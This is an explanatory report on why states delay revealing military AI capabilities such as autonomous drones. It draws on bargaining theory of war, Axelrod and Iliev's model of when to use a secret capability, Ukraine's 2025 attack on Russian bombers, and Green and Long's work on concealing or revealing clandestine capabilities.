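# Why states delay revealing military AI, and why rivals struggle to verify it

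## What it means to hide a military AI capability

Military artificial intelligence is software that does some of the perceiving, deciding or steering that soldiers used to do. Armed forces use it to sort surveillance images, plan operations and, increasingly, guide weapons. A drone is autonomous to the extent that it can navigate, find targets or select among them without a person directing each step. Any state that builds such a weapon must decide whether to let others know. Revealing it may deter rivals from war and keep allies loyal, but hiding it may help the state do better in a war that comes anyway, because the enemy will not have prepared. Governments faced this choice over submarines, nuclear bombs and radar-evading aircraft decades before modern AI, and most of the theory is based on those weapons.

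Defence officials often use the word "capability" to mean hardware. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, corrects this with the Pentagon's own dictionary, which defines a capability as the ability to do a task under stated conditions and to a stated level of performance. "A tank is not a capability," he writes. With an amphibious ship, the capability is putting troops ashore from it, not the ship itself.

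Software can give identical equipment very different capabilities. Suppose two fleets each have a thousand drones of the same make, with the same cameras, batteries and onboard processors. In one fleet, a pilot steers each drone by radio. The drones in the other carry extra software that lets them navigate and find targets when an enemy jams their radio links. Nobody could tell the fleets apart on a parade ground or in a satellite photograph, and someone watching them on exercise might not be able to either, as long as the radios worked. The fleets differ only in what they can do when jammed, which may not happen until a war starts.

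The example is close to existing weapons. Molfar Intelligence Institute's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range arms, describes drones and missiles that keep homing on a target after they lose contact with the operator. Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports that Ukrainian investigators learned what the drone had been programmed to look for only after the strike, when they searched its wreckage. They found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer, with the object-recognition code on it unencrypted.

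### Existence, performance and method

A state can hide that a project exists, how well the result performs, and how it works. The American stealth programme of the late 1970s kept all three secret at first and later revealed some of them. By the summer of 1977 the Pentagon had concluded that it could build aircraft that existing air defences could not successfully engage. It raised its investment roughly tenfold and classified the programme's existence. Three years later annual funding had grown a hundredfold, many more people knew, and the story had leaked to a magazine, a newspaper and a television network. Defense Secretary Harold Brown then called a news conference, where he confirmed that the technology existed and summarised its performance by saying that existing air defences could not successfully intercept the aircraft (transcript in Pentagon 1980).

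He showed no aircraft, and the details stayed secret. His under secretary for research, Perry (1980), in *Statement by William J. Perry*, announced a "new security line" around whatever could help Soviet engineers find a countermeasure, meaning a change on their side that would make the new aircraft less effective or ineffective. The line covered the techniques, how well each one worked, the characteristics of particular vehicles, and the programme's budgets and schedules.

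Where to draw such a line is a matter of judgement, and Brown's critics thought he had judged badly. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Conclusion on 'Stealth' disclosure*, a House subcommittee called the announcement a serious mistake that had damaged national security, and attributed it to election-year politics. Brown had denied that motive at the time. He said he would have kept the secret as long as he could, and that the leaks had left him no credible way to deny the programme.

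The three secrets also overlap. On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official account of how it had built the atomic bomb. By then everyone knew that the bomb existed and how powerful it was. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, was content to release the outline because he held back the most advanced technical secrets. But an outline can save a rival a lot of time. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that Soviet engineers used the report as a checklist of problems to solve, and that spies filled some of the gaps. The essay quotes the historian Michael Gordin, who judged Groves's critics "more right than wrong".

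For the autonomous fleet, the first secret would be that the state has a project on flying through jamming. The second would be how many of the thousand aircraft still reach their targets under heavy jamming. The third would be the method, such as matching the camera's view of the ground to stored images. A rival that hears only of the project might start preparing in case it succeeds, while one that learns the method could try to defeat the cameras with smoke or decoys.

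### Capabilities that depend on secrecy

Most weapons lose little of their military effect when an adversary learns about them, as Green and Long (2017) observe of new tanks and missiles in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. They use the term "clandestine capability" for one that loses much or all of its effect once the adversary learns of it. One of their examples is the alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles before launch by cyber and electronic means. Such an attack exploits a flaw in the missile system. If North Korea's engineers understood the flaw, they could fix it, and the American capability would largely or entirely disappear.

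The autonomous fleet falls somewhere between the tank and the cyberattack. A rival that discovered it could not simply fix a flaw in its own equipment, because the fleet's software does not depend on one. But the rival could stop buying jammers and spend the money on guns, nets and interceptor drones. The fleet would then lose some of its effect, perhaps most, depending on how good those alternatives are and how fast the rival can field them. Not every military AI capability is therefore clandestine in Green and Long's sense, because that depends on what the other side could do if it knew about the capability.

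A state that keeps a capability secret in this way gives up the political benefit of deterring enemies with it, because a threat can't affect an enemy's choice unless he knows about it beforehand. Green and Long illustrate this with Stanley Kubrick's 1964 comedy *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a Doomsday Machine that will automatically destroy all life on earth if the United States launches a nuclear attack. The Soviets have told nobody about the machine, which their leader planned to announce the following week, when a rogue American general sends his bombers. Dr. Strangelove, the president's scientific adviser, tells the Soviet ambassador that the whole point of the machine "is lost … if you keep it a secret".

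The film's Soviet leader could have announced his machine without making it less effective, an option the owner of a clandestine capability lacks. But rivals have good reason to discount a bare claim. When the ambassador reveals the machine, the American General Turgidson dismisses it as "an obvious commie trick". For deterrence, disclosure therefore means showing a capability in a way that rivals can believe, through a test, a display, an inspection or actual use. A convincing demonstration is also what would most likely help a rival design a countermeasure. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that how states handle this trade-off depends on whether the state could duplicate the capability and whether the adversary could counter it.

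Hiding a capability can fail to deter rivals and even encourage them to attack. Mahnken (2020) warns in *Selective Disclosure* that rivals who discount real but classified American capabilities will misjudge the military balance and may grow confident enough to use force. This claim about how wars start needs a supporting argument.

### Why two rational states might fight

The standard argument begins with the puzzle of why states fight when war is costly for both sides. Both should prefer a settlement that gives each roughly what it would have won, without the destruction. A government's expectation that it would gain more from fighting than it would lose is therefore not enough to explain why it fought. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks what stopped it from getting as much or more by negotiating.

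There is usually room for a deal that both sides prefer to war. In a simple example, two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. The first would win a war 70 per cent of the time, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the first state and 30 − 10 = 20 to the second, so both are better off with any division that gives the first state between 60 and 80. In general, if *p* is the first state's chance of winning and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the two sides' costs, all as shares of the prize, the bargaining range for the first state's share runs from *p* − *c*₁ to *p* + *c*₂. The width of this range is the sum of the costs, so a more destructive war leaves more deals that both sides prefer to fighting.

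The result assumes that neither government likes gambling with its survival, and that the two can divide the prize or make up the difference in some other way. Fearon considers these assumptions mild. He accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war, but doubts that many prizes are truly indivisible. Powell (2006) later argued that such cases are really failures of commitment, which this report discusses below.

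If acceptable deals nearly always exist, something must keep governments from finding or trusting them. One obstacle is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Suppose the first state has the autonomous fleet, and its 70 per cent chance of winning depends on it. The rival believes that it faces the remote-controlled fleet, which its jammers would ground, and puts the first state's chance at only 40 per cent. The rival therefore expects to get 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and will concede no more than 50. The first state expects 70 − 10 = 60, so it will not accept less than 60. No deal is acceptable to both, although both governments have reasoned correctly from what they know. This happens whenever the gap between the two estimates, here 30 points, exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting, here 20.

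Ignorance alone does not explain why states fight, because the first state could reveal its strength. Both sides would gain if they shared what they knew and found a deal that was better than fighting. But each also wants a good share of that deal, which gives it a reason to misrepresent its strength. Even a state whose drones depend on remote control would claim that they can fly through jamming, so its rival learns nothing from the claim. Fearon argues that a signal is informative only if it carries a burden or risk that a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to accept. Mobilising troops can be such a signal, but it can also lead to war.

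A live demonstration against powerful jammers would be convincing, but because the weapon is clandestine, revealing it would also help the rival counter it. Suppose the rival buys interceptors after the demonstration, and the first state's chance of victory falls from 70 to 50 per cent. The new bargaining range runs from 40 to 60. The first state's best possible settlement is now worth 60, the same as it expected from fighting with its secret intact. On these numbers, demonstrating the weapon could be better than a surprise war only if countermeasures reduced the state's chance of victory by fewer than 20 points, which is again the combined cost of war. A tank would easily meet that condition, but a cyberattack that one repair can defeat probably would not.

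Fearon uses the 1904 war between Japan and Russia as a historical example. Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed, but the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence on Russian forces in the region, and it knew how a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but the Tsar's government made no real concession. Japan could not convince Russia of its strength by talking, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. The case fits Fearon's argument well, but he says only that hidden capabilities plausibly help to explain such disagreements, and he admits that nobody had yet worked out the theoretical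 logic.

The other obstacle arises even when both sides know everything. Suppose the first state has only remote-controlled drones today and would win 40 per cent of the time, and everyone knows its new software will raise that to 70 per cent next year. A war now is worth 50 to the rival. If the rival waits, the first state can demand up to 80 next year and leave it 20. The first state would promise to ask for no more than 45, which both prefer to fighting today, but no court will enforce that promise once the software is ready. Any concessions it makes before then may not make up for the rival's later loss. The rival may then launch a preventive attack to stop the first state from gaining the capability. In Fearon's account, the rival attacks because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, even if it expects no invasion.

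Commitment can also fail when striking first brings a large advantage. Fearon compares the two states to gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but cannot trust each other not to shoot from behind. A weapon that works best on an enemy who has never seen it could put two states in a similar position.

Neither obstacle makes war inevitable. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular dispute ends in fighting depends partly on chance. States routinely keep military secrets and mostly stay at peace. The bargaining argument explains how a hidden fleet could contribute to a war but gives no estimate of how often that would happen.

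The two fleets raise three questions. Why would the owner of the autonomous fleet wait when it could use or demonstrate the software now? What can rivals find out in the meantime if the aircraft look the same from outside? And does their uncertainty lead them to hold back, arm faster, or attack before the answer becomes clear?

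## When it pays to keep a secret capability for later

The owner of the autonomous fleet has a reason to wait if using the software once would ruin its value for later use. Intelligence services have long faced this problem with double agents. An agent can send the enemy accurate reports for years and then tell one important lie, after which the enemy will probably stop believing him. *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) argues that spies, cracked codes, new weapons and sudden changes in military routine all present the same problem. A state usually has to risk exposing the means it uses to surprise an opponent, so it must decide whether to use them now or save them for an event that may matter more.

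A famous but doubtful example comes from Ultra, the British codebreaking effort of the Second World War. According to one account, Britain chose not to use decoded warnings about the German air raid on Coventry in 1940, because a well-prepared defence might have revealed that Britain could read German messages. Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute this account.

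Axelrod's solution is for the state to hold the capability back until the stakes reach a threshold, and to use it whenever they do. He illustrates the rule with a dice game in which waiting for a good roll costs money. On average, a player who acts on any roll makes $7, one who waits for a three or higher makes $8.25, and one who waits for a six loses $3, because the waiting costs more than the six pays.

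### A formula for waiting

In *Timing of cyber conflict* (2014), Axelrod and Iliev worked out the same trade-off for computer attacks. Their typical case is a state with a zero-day exploit, an attack through a software flaw that the maker doesn't yet know about. Each year the state sees what is at stake and chooses whether to use the exploit. It doesn't know what the stakes will be in later years, only how likely each level is. If it waits, the target may find and repair the flaw.

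The model uses these quantities:

- *s*, the stakes: what the state would gain by using the capability this year.
- *T*, the threshold: the lowest stakes at which the state will use it.
- *G*(*T*), the average gain on the occasions when the state does use it.
- *w*, the discount factor: what a gain of 1 next year is worth today. Axelrod and Iliev take 0.9 as typical.
- *P*, persistence: the chance that the capability still works next year if the state does not use it now.
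- *S*, survival if used: the chance that it still works next year if the state does use it now. Axelrod and Iliev call this "Stealth".

Let *V* be the value of holding the capability. In a year when the stakes reach the threshold, the state gains *G*(*T*) and keeps a chance *S* of having the capability next year. In any other year it gains nothing, but keeps the better chance *P*. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives

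*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*) × [*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)] × *wPV*

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*G*(*T*) / [(1 − *wP*) + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)].

The best threshold maximizes *V*. Axelrod and Iliev show how to find it using an example in which the roll of a fair six-sided die sets the stakes each year, the discount factor is 0.9, and using the capability halves its chance of lasting the year, so *S* = *P*/2.

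Suppose persistence is 0.8 and the state acts on a three or better. Four of the six faces qualify, so the probability of acting is 4/6, and the average gain is (3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/4 = 4.5. The top of the fraction is 4/6 × 4.5 = 3. The bottom is (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) + 4/6 × 0.9 × (0.8 − 0.4), which is 0.28 + 0.24 = 0.52. The capability is worth 3/0.52 = 5.77 under this policy. The table gives Axelrod and Iliev's values for every threshold at three levels of persistence, with the best policy in bold.

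| Use at this roll or higher | *P* = 0.1 | *P* = 0.8 | *P* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3.66** | 5.47 | 6.36 |
| 2 | 3.52 | 5.75 | 7.02 |
| 3 | 3.19 | **5.77** | 7.50 |
| 4 | 2.68 | 5.43 | **7.69** |
| 5 | 1.98 | 4.58 | 7.33 |
| 6 | 1.09 | 2.94 | 5.71 |

When persistence is 0.1, the capability will probably be useless next year whatever the state does, so the state should act on any roll. When persistence is 1, the capability stays useful indefinitely, and the state should wait for a four or higher. A threshold close to the best one gives nearly the same value. At *P* = 0.8, waiting for at least a three instead of a two adds only 0.02, while holding out for a six loses about half the value.

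The threshold falls as the chance that a weapon survives being used (*S*) rises, because a state that can probably use its weapon again has little reason to save it. With persistence fixed at 0.8, the best threshold is 3 when *S* is 0.4, 2 when *S* is 0.5, and 1 when *S* is 0.7.

The same algebra gives a test for any single year. Using the capability yields *s* + *wSV* and waiting yields *wPV*, so the state should act when *s* is greater than *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*. In the worked example, that threshold is 0.9 × 0.4 × 5.77, or about 2.08, so the state should wait on a roll of two and act on a roll of three or more. The important quantity is *P* − *S*, the amount by which using the capability lowers its chance of lasting.

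Waiting also makes more sense when the stakes vary widely. Criminals who steal credit card numbers can expect about the same payoff every time, so they should use an exploit as soon as they can and for as long as they can. In international politics, a few events matter far more than the rest. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by assigning stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 to the six faces of the die. With *P* = 0.8 and *S* = 0.4, the best policy is then to wait for at least a four, where the stakes are 8, instead of a three. In his 1979 article, Axelrod suggested that treaty drafters could divide a withdrawal or disarmament plan into stages of roughly equal importance, so that there is never an especially good moment to cheat.

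A state gains the most by waiting to use a secret capability when using it would probably ruin it, when it would probably remain effective if unused, and when rare events carry very high stakes.

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to several real cases, including Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The worm relied on four zero-day exploits, and a patch for one of them could have weakened it, so its persistence was probably low. Its designers also hid it well enough that it went undetected for 17 months. With low persistence, a good chance of surviving use and very high stakes, the best choice in the model is to use the worm as soon as possible, and the attackers apparently did.

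Axelrod and Iliev's example of impatience is China's halt to rare-earth exports in September 2010, after Japan detained the captain of a Chinese fishing trawler. China then supplied 97 per cent of the world's exports of these metals, which electronics manufacturers need, and Japan released the captain within three days. Other countries had been happy to close their own mines and buy cheaply from China, so China's power to cut them off might have lasted for years. Once China had used it, Japan, the United States and others began investing in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved the weapon for a bigger dispute. But China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025 and manufacturers abroad ran short again, so Axelrod and Iliev seem to have underestimated *S*, how well the weapon would survive its first use. A government will struggle to judge *S* before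 using a weapon if it is hard to judge even four years afterwards.

### How a short-lived secret changes the choice

The two fleets show how much the decision to wait depends on persistence. Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32, where 1 is a border incident and 32 is a war over the whole territory. Suppose the fleet's chance of staying effective after use is only 0.3, because a rival that watches drones fly through its jamming will start buying guns and interceptors. If the rival is unlikely to discover the software or prepare for it by chance, persistence, the fleet's chance of staying effective while unused, might be 0.9. The owner should then save the fleet for stakes of 16 or 32, which come up about once every three years.

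If persistence is instead 0.4, perhaps because the rival's engineers are close to building the same software and know how to defeat it, the owner should use the fleet for anything bigger than the smallest incident. Using it reveals just as much as before, but the secret probably would not have lasted anyway. The model implies that a state does not gain by waiting when rivals will soon counter or overtake its military AI, because waiting then protects very little. This contradicts the common assumption that a state with a secret weapon always gains by waiting.

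Axelrod and Iliev reach a similar conclusion about the market for zero-day exploits. As more people search for flaws, someone else is more likely to find a given flaw and sell it to the target, so persistence falls and owners use their exploits sooner. The evidence at the time suggested that most flaws were likely to stay undiscovered by others. Over three years, other researchers independently found only 3 to 5 per cent of the hundreds of known vulnerabilities in Chrome and Firefox. Anything that speeds up the search, including AI, would make such figures a poor guide to persistence today.

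Faster research could also shorten the life of older secrets. OpenAI describes a hypothetical world in which, by 2030, AI has made undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster. Navies plan submarines decades ahead on the assumption that they will stay hard to find. In this scenario, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensing would have passed the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The scenario shows how a capability can lose its persistence without any spy or leak, though it is not evidence that submarines are becoming easier to find.

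The model is of limited use for AI because it treats a capability as either working or useless. That assumption suits a software flaw that one repair can close. But if a rival copies the autonomous fleet's software, the original fleet can still fly through jamming. Its owner loses its lead, perhaps gradually, and each later use is worth less. A better model of an AI race would let the gains shrink over time.

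Every roll of the die also yields at least 1, so using the capability always brings some gain. In peacetime, a real attack could easily do the attacker more harm than good by provoking retaliation or losing allies. It would then not be worthwhile even if the capability would soon stop being secret. Axelrod and Iliev recognise that the calculation should include such harms. Stuxnet, for example, broke a precedent against using cyberattacks for industrial sabotage. Axelrod and Iliev suspect that the attackers gave this too little weight because they did not expect the code to escape.

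### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

Ukraine's attack on Russia's long-range bombers on 1 June 2025 offers a partial test. Ukraine struck the aircraft on the ground with small drones that it had hidden inside Russia. *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes how the operation worked. Planning reportedly began more than 18 months earlier. Ukrainian agents smuggled in about 150 drones and 300 explosive charges, and hid the drones in wooden cabins on ordinary cargo trucks. The Russian drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, parked near the air bases. The cabin roofs then opened by remote control, and 117 drones took off too close to their targets for the air defences to react. Most of the people involved knew only their own part of the plan, according to RBC-Ukraine, and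 the pilots received specific targets with little other information.

Ukraine's damage figures are much higher than most others. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU) first said that it had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed most of them. Its later account, *June 1, 2025*, described all 41 as "destroyed". American officials estimated that the drones hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). A senior NATO official said that 40 aircraft were damaged, including at least 10 to 13 destroyed, according to Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025).

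Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) gives the most transparent count, made by matching videos of the attack with satellite images. It lists 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged, and reports that the attack on a fifth base failed when the explosives went off on the road. Outside estimates of destroyed aircraft are close to one another; they differ mostly on damage, which is harder to see from above. A German general quoted by StratNews Global put the damage at about 10 per cent of the long-range bomber fleet and expected no immediate reduction in Russian strikes.

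Autonomy seems to have played a supporting role. Pilots steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks, helped by ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that keeps a drone stable when the connection is slow. According to the SSU, some drones lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route, and their warheads went off automatically on contact with the target. If so, those drones had a simple version of the capability that distinguishes the autonomous fleet. CSIS thinks Ukraine probably also trained AI on old Soviet bombers in its museums and used it to pick out weak points on the aircraft, but found no public confirmation of autonomous strikes. Federico Borsari, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), also found no direct evidence that AI guided the final approach, and credits the success to planning and deception. The operation is therefore better evidence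 about hidden weapons in general than about hidden AI.

Ukraine spent its 18 months of secrecy building a capability, whereas Axelrod's model is about when to use one that already works. Public accounts do not show that Ukraine had the drones ready near the bases and then held them back for a better moment, which is the kind of patience Axelrod recommended. Once the drones were inside Russia, a customs search or a curious driver could have exposed them, so persistence must have been low. The stakes were high because Russia was using these bombers to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. Under the model, Ukraine should therefore have struck as soon as everything was ready, and at every base at once, because a second attempt would be much harder. Ukraine's behaviour is consistent with this, but a military planner who had never heard of the model might well have done the same.

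Ukraine may also have chosen the date for political reasons. It struck just before a second round of direct peace talks, and CEPA interprets this as an attempt to strengthen its bargaining position, which did not change Russia's demands. President Zelensky said that Ukraine would not have struck if Russia had agreed to a ceasefire, according to The Kyiv Independent. This is a problem for the model, which assumes that the state's actions do not affect the stakes. One American official told Reuters that the attack could push Moscow towards a much harsher negotiating position, in which case using the weapon would have raised the stakes of what came next.

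Russia began to adapt within days, moving dozens of bombers to bases farther from Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Builds Protective Bunkers at Airbases* (2025). By early July, satellite images of the Khalino airfield in the Kursk region showed ten earth-covered bunkers, twelve uncovered concrete shelters and eight hangar-like structures. But the response was uneven. Ukrinform's *Russia building protective structures at airbases following Operation Spiderweb* reports that images taken on 9 July showed no such work at Dzhankoi in occupied Crimea.

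The attack also alerted uninvolved states. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* reports that the US Air Force chief of staff wondered aloud the next day what his own service would do against such an operation. Using a new method can therefore reduce its persistence for everyone who might want to try it. Ukraine did protect part of the secret. The trucks blew up after the launch, which CSIS interprets as a way to stop Russia from studying or copying the equipment. Self-destruction raises the method's chance of survival if used, but it doesn't stop the enemy from building shelters.

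### Showing a capability without using it

Axelrod and Iliev's formula is about when to use a capability, and a state that only wants to deter a rival needs a different calculation. Unlike a strike that destroys aircraft or centrifuges, a demonstration achieves something only if the rival believes what it sees and changes its behaviour. The state can also control how much it reveals, as the Pentagon tried to do with stealth aircraft in 1980, so a capability may survive a careful demonstration better than use in war.

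To include demonstration in the model, we give it its own gain, *d*, and its own chance of survival, *S*ᵈ. By the same reasoning as before, a single demonstration is better than waiting if *d* is greater than *w*(*P* − *S*ᵈ)*V*. Suppose that showing the autonomous fleet harms its chances of survival half as much as using it. In the long-lived case, where persistence is 0.9, the demonstration must be worth at least 5.8, which is more than the gain from using the fleet in a minor crisis. In the short-lived case, where persistence is 0.4, it need only be worth about 0.7. A short-lived secret therefore favours early disclosure, which does not require a war, for the same reason that it favours early use.

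The harder problem is that *d* depends on the rival. A successful demonstration may prevent the crisis the state was saving the weapon for, which would lower the value of keeping it. A demonstration that frightens the rival may lead it to arm. Sometimes the state wants that reaction. Mahnken observes that disclosure can provoke rivals into spending on defences against a capability they only partly understand. Green and Long's conditions on how easily each side can replace or counter a capability help determine *S*ᵈ.

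*Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a December 2024 CSIS report by Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu, studies disclosure during a crisis. Its formal model has two long-term rivals, an aggressor that wants to change the status quo and a defender, and each sees any gain by the other as its own loss. As in Fearon's account, neither knows the other's full strength or resolve. The report finds three situations in which revealing a secret capability is rational.

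A state can reveal a secret capability instead of using force. This works if the state is much stronger than its rival realises, because the demonstration corrects the rival's estimate without the cost and danger of a military confrontation. The report gives the example of China showing a new weapon in a dispute with the Philippines instead of sending more ships. The rival's intelligence services must notice the demonstration and understand what it implies about the balance of power, so the state has to support it with diplomacy and deliberate messages.

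When the two sides are about equally strong, a defender can reveal a capability to reduce risk. The aggressor in this case is gambling, perhaps because its leaders fear losses at home and will accept a low chance of success to avoid them. Evidence that its chances are worse than it thought may persuade it to reconsider, and may give both sides time to negotiate. In a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan, for example, the United States could demonstrate a hidden technology and send fewer aircraft carriers and bombers.

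States can also reveal capabilities to compensate for setbacks. A poor performance in one war lowers everyone's estimate of how a state would do in another. Jensen and colleagues expect Russia to show off new weapons more often than the United States in the coming years, because its losses in Ukraine have damaged its reputation.

These findings are a useful list of motives, but each depends on the rival drawing the right conclusion. That is hard to count on in the risk-reduction case, where the defender reveals its weapon because the aggressor is already misjudging the odds. Leaders desperate enough to gamble may ignore the demonstration, or launch a preventive attack before the new weapon is ready in large numbers. In the compensation case, a state with a damaged reputation has an obvious motive to exaggerate, which is the problem Fearon identified with boasting.

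Jensen and colleagues contrast their approach with that of Axelrod, who they say saw little use in revealing new capabilities before a war. That is a fair description of his main argument, but a footnote in his 1979 article allows for an exception. If a secret has a steady chance of leaking each year, and important events are rare in peacetime, it may lose much of its value before the next one. A state that expects a long peace may do better to reveal the secret to influence its rival's defence budget and deployments. Axelrod credits the point to William R. Harris. It long predates modern AI, but it applies to a state that expects its lead in military software to be short.

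### Learning, bureaucracy and training

The rival in Axelrod and Iliev's model is passive. It has a fixed chance of finding the flaw each year, and it never considers what the other side might be saving for later. Axelrod and Iliev say that a fuller treatment would let both sides attack, defend and learn from each other. They do conclude that a defender should not judge its own vulnerability by what happens when little is at stake, because an attacker may be waiting for something bigger. In 1979 Axelrod suspected that leaders tend to make this mistake and become overconfident in their predictions just as the stakes get large.

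A rival that took the risk of surprise seriously would prepare for attacks it could not predict in detail. Concrete shelters protect bombers from drones whether a pilot or a computer is steering, and Russia could have built them before June 2025 without knowing anything about Ukraine's plan to attack its bombers. General defences like these shorten the time a capability stays useful, even if it remains secret, and the owner might not find out until it tried to use the capability.

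In the models, a government is also a single person who knows the stakes, the capability's persistence and its chance of surviving use. In practice, strict secrecy divides that knowledge among different people. Engineers who understand the autonomous fleet may know little about a diplomatic crisis, and the diplomats may not know that the fleet exists. Jensen and colleagues doubt that bureaucracies can stay patient enough to keep a capability concealed. Officials tend to exaggerate threats and use alarming reports to support positions they already hold, and the resulting pressure can force a government to disclose too early.

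Bureaucratic incentives can also lead a government to keep a capability secret for too long. A House subcommittee rebuked Harold Brown for announcing stealth technology, but an official who lets a secret capability become obsolete is unlikely to be rebuked. A government could therefore keep the autonomous fleet hidden long after the formula implies it should be used or shown, and an outside observer could easily mistake the delay for strategy.

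Training also makes secrecy difficult in practice. A force that has never practised with a weapon may not be able to use it effectively. Crews need to fly the autonomous fleet under jamming to learn how it behaves, and a rival may be listening when they do. Simulators can replace some of this practice, and museum aircraft gave Ukraine a way to study its targets at home, but neither can reproduce everything an enemy's jammers might do.

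In the model, exercises raise the gain from each use and lower persistence. If realistic exercises reduced the persistence of the long-lived version of the autonomous fleet from 0.9 to 0.7, the fleet's value would fall from 21.6 to 17.0. The exercises would therefore be worthwhile only if they made the drones at least 27 per cent more effective each time the state used them. An improvement of that size is quite plausible for new software that has never been tested against a real jammer.

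## Showing strength to deter, hiding it to win

The rule for timing a demonstration did not settle how much a demonstration would shorten the capability's useful life, or how much the state would lose if the capability stopped working. Brendan Green and Austin Long, two American political scientists, propose a condition for each. A state should hide a capability that it could not replace and that its rival could easily counter. It can risk showing one that it could replace or that the rival would struggle to counter.

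### The argument step by step

Revealing a capability brings political gains but also helps the rival find a countermeasure. This trade-off seems to favor keeping fragile capabilities secret permanently, and Green and Long report that most of the academic literature offers little reason for states to reveal them. If states never did, rivals would not learn of each other's most fragile advantages, and deterrence would often fail for the reason Fearon gave.

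Green and Long reply that the value of disclosure depends on whether its political gains last. Long describes three situations in International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021). In a major war, the state uses what it has. In a crisis, it can stop a rival from escalating by revealing a capability, but the rival may back down, fix the weakness it has just learned about, and reopen the dispute two years later. In a long peacetime competition, he argues, the state can make its political gains last.

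Jensen and colleagues, who found three situations in which a state should reveal a secret during a crisis, are more optimistic about the middle case. Long accepts that gaining two years may sometimes be worthwhile. His claim about peacetime needs more support, since a rival can fix a weakness in peacetime too. The claim is most convincing when disclosure pushes the rival into a decision that is slow to reverse. For example, a navy that has started building a new class of submarine will probably have to keep the design for decades.

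Whether a state should risk revealing a capability depends on two conditions. The first, which Green and Long call "uniqueness", is whether the state has no other way to do the same job. The second is how quickly and cheaply the adversary could respond. Long expects a capability that is unique and easy to counter to stay secret forever. If it is neither, he thinks the state can safely reveal it "all day long". He finds the other two combinations harder to judge.

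Under the formula from the previous section, a demonstration is worthwhile if its gain exceeds *w*(*P* − *S*ᵈ)*V*. *P* − *S*ᵈ is large when the rival can respond easily, and *V* is large when the state has no substitute for the capability. Suppose *w* is 0.9, *V* is 20, and a demonstration cuts the capability's chance of lasting the year by 0.5. The expected loss is 9. It would fall to 0.9 if a substitute could do nine-tenths of the job. It would also fall to 0.9 if there were no substitute but the rival was so slow that the demonstration cut the chance of lasting by only 0.05. Because the formula multiplies the two quantities, either a good substitute or a slow rival can keep the expected loss small.

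### Submarines, jamming, an airliner and stealth

Green and Long's main case is the American hunt for Soviet ballistic-missile submarines, which carried nuclear weapons and depended on staying hidden. In the 1960s the US Navy tracked them very successfully. Long says the tracking gave Washington unusually good warning of any Soviet preparations for a major war, and that Washington had few other sources of such warning. American officials also feared that the Soviets could make their submarines quieter once they understood the problem. The United States guarded the capability closely because it was unique and the Soviets could counter it.

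A spy ring in the US Navy led by John Walker then revealed it to Moscow, though not to the public. The Soviets built missiles with a much longer range and moved their submarines to waters near home, where other Soviet forces could protect them. The United States took years to recover part of what it had lost. This supports the judgement that the secret was worth keeping, but the Soviets may have had other reasons for moving their submarines. Holmes points out that longer-range missiles let them act on a long-standing preference for defence.

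In the 1980s American admirals talked much more openly about finding Soviet submarines, including in testimony to Congress. Long thinks they did so because they had become confident that Soviet industry would struggle to build quiet submarines, whatever it learned. A former policymaker told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain of American military and industrial power that was too high to climb. Long thinks this worked fairly well, although the policymaker's account is not evidence of how the Soviets reacted.

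The change between the two periods may also have been less sharp than this suggests. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst would have inferred from American statements since 1970 that Soviet missile submarines were targets. Green and Long could answer that real disclosure came later, because saying that a submarine is a target does not prove that one can find it.

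The timing of Soviet advances in submarine quieting is a harder problem for Green and Long. The foreword to Cote's history of the contest dates the arrival of "truly quiet" Soviet nuclear submarines to the mid-1980s, just when American officials were supposedly relying on Soviet industry to fail. If that date is right, either the officials misjudged how well the Soviets could respond, or they were advertising an advantage that was about to shrink anyway. Advertising a shrinking advantage would still have made sense, because there is more reason to reveal a secret early if it won't last, but that is not the reason Green and Long give.

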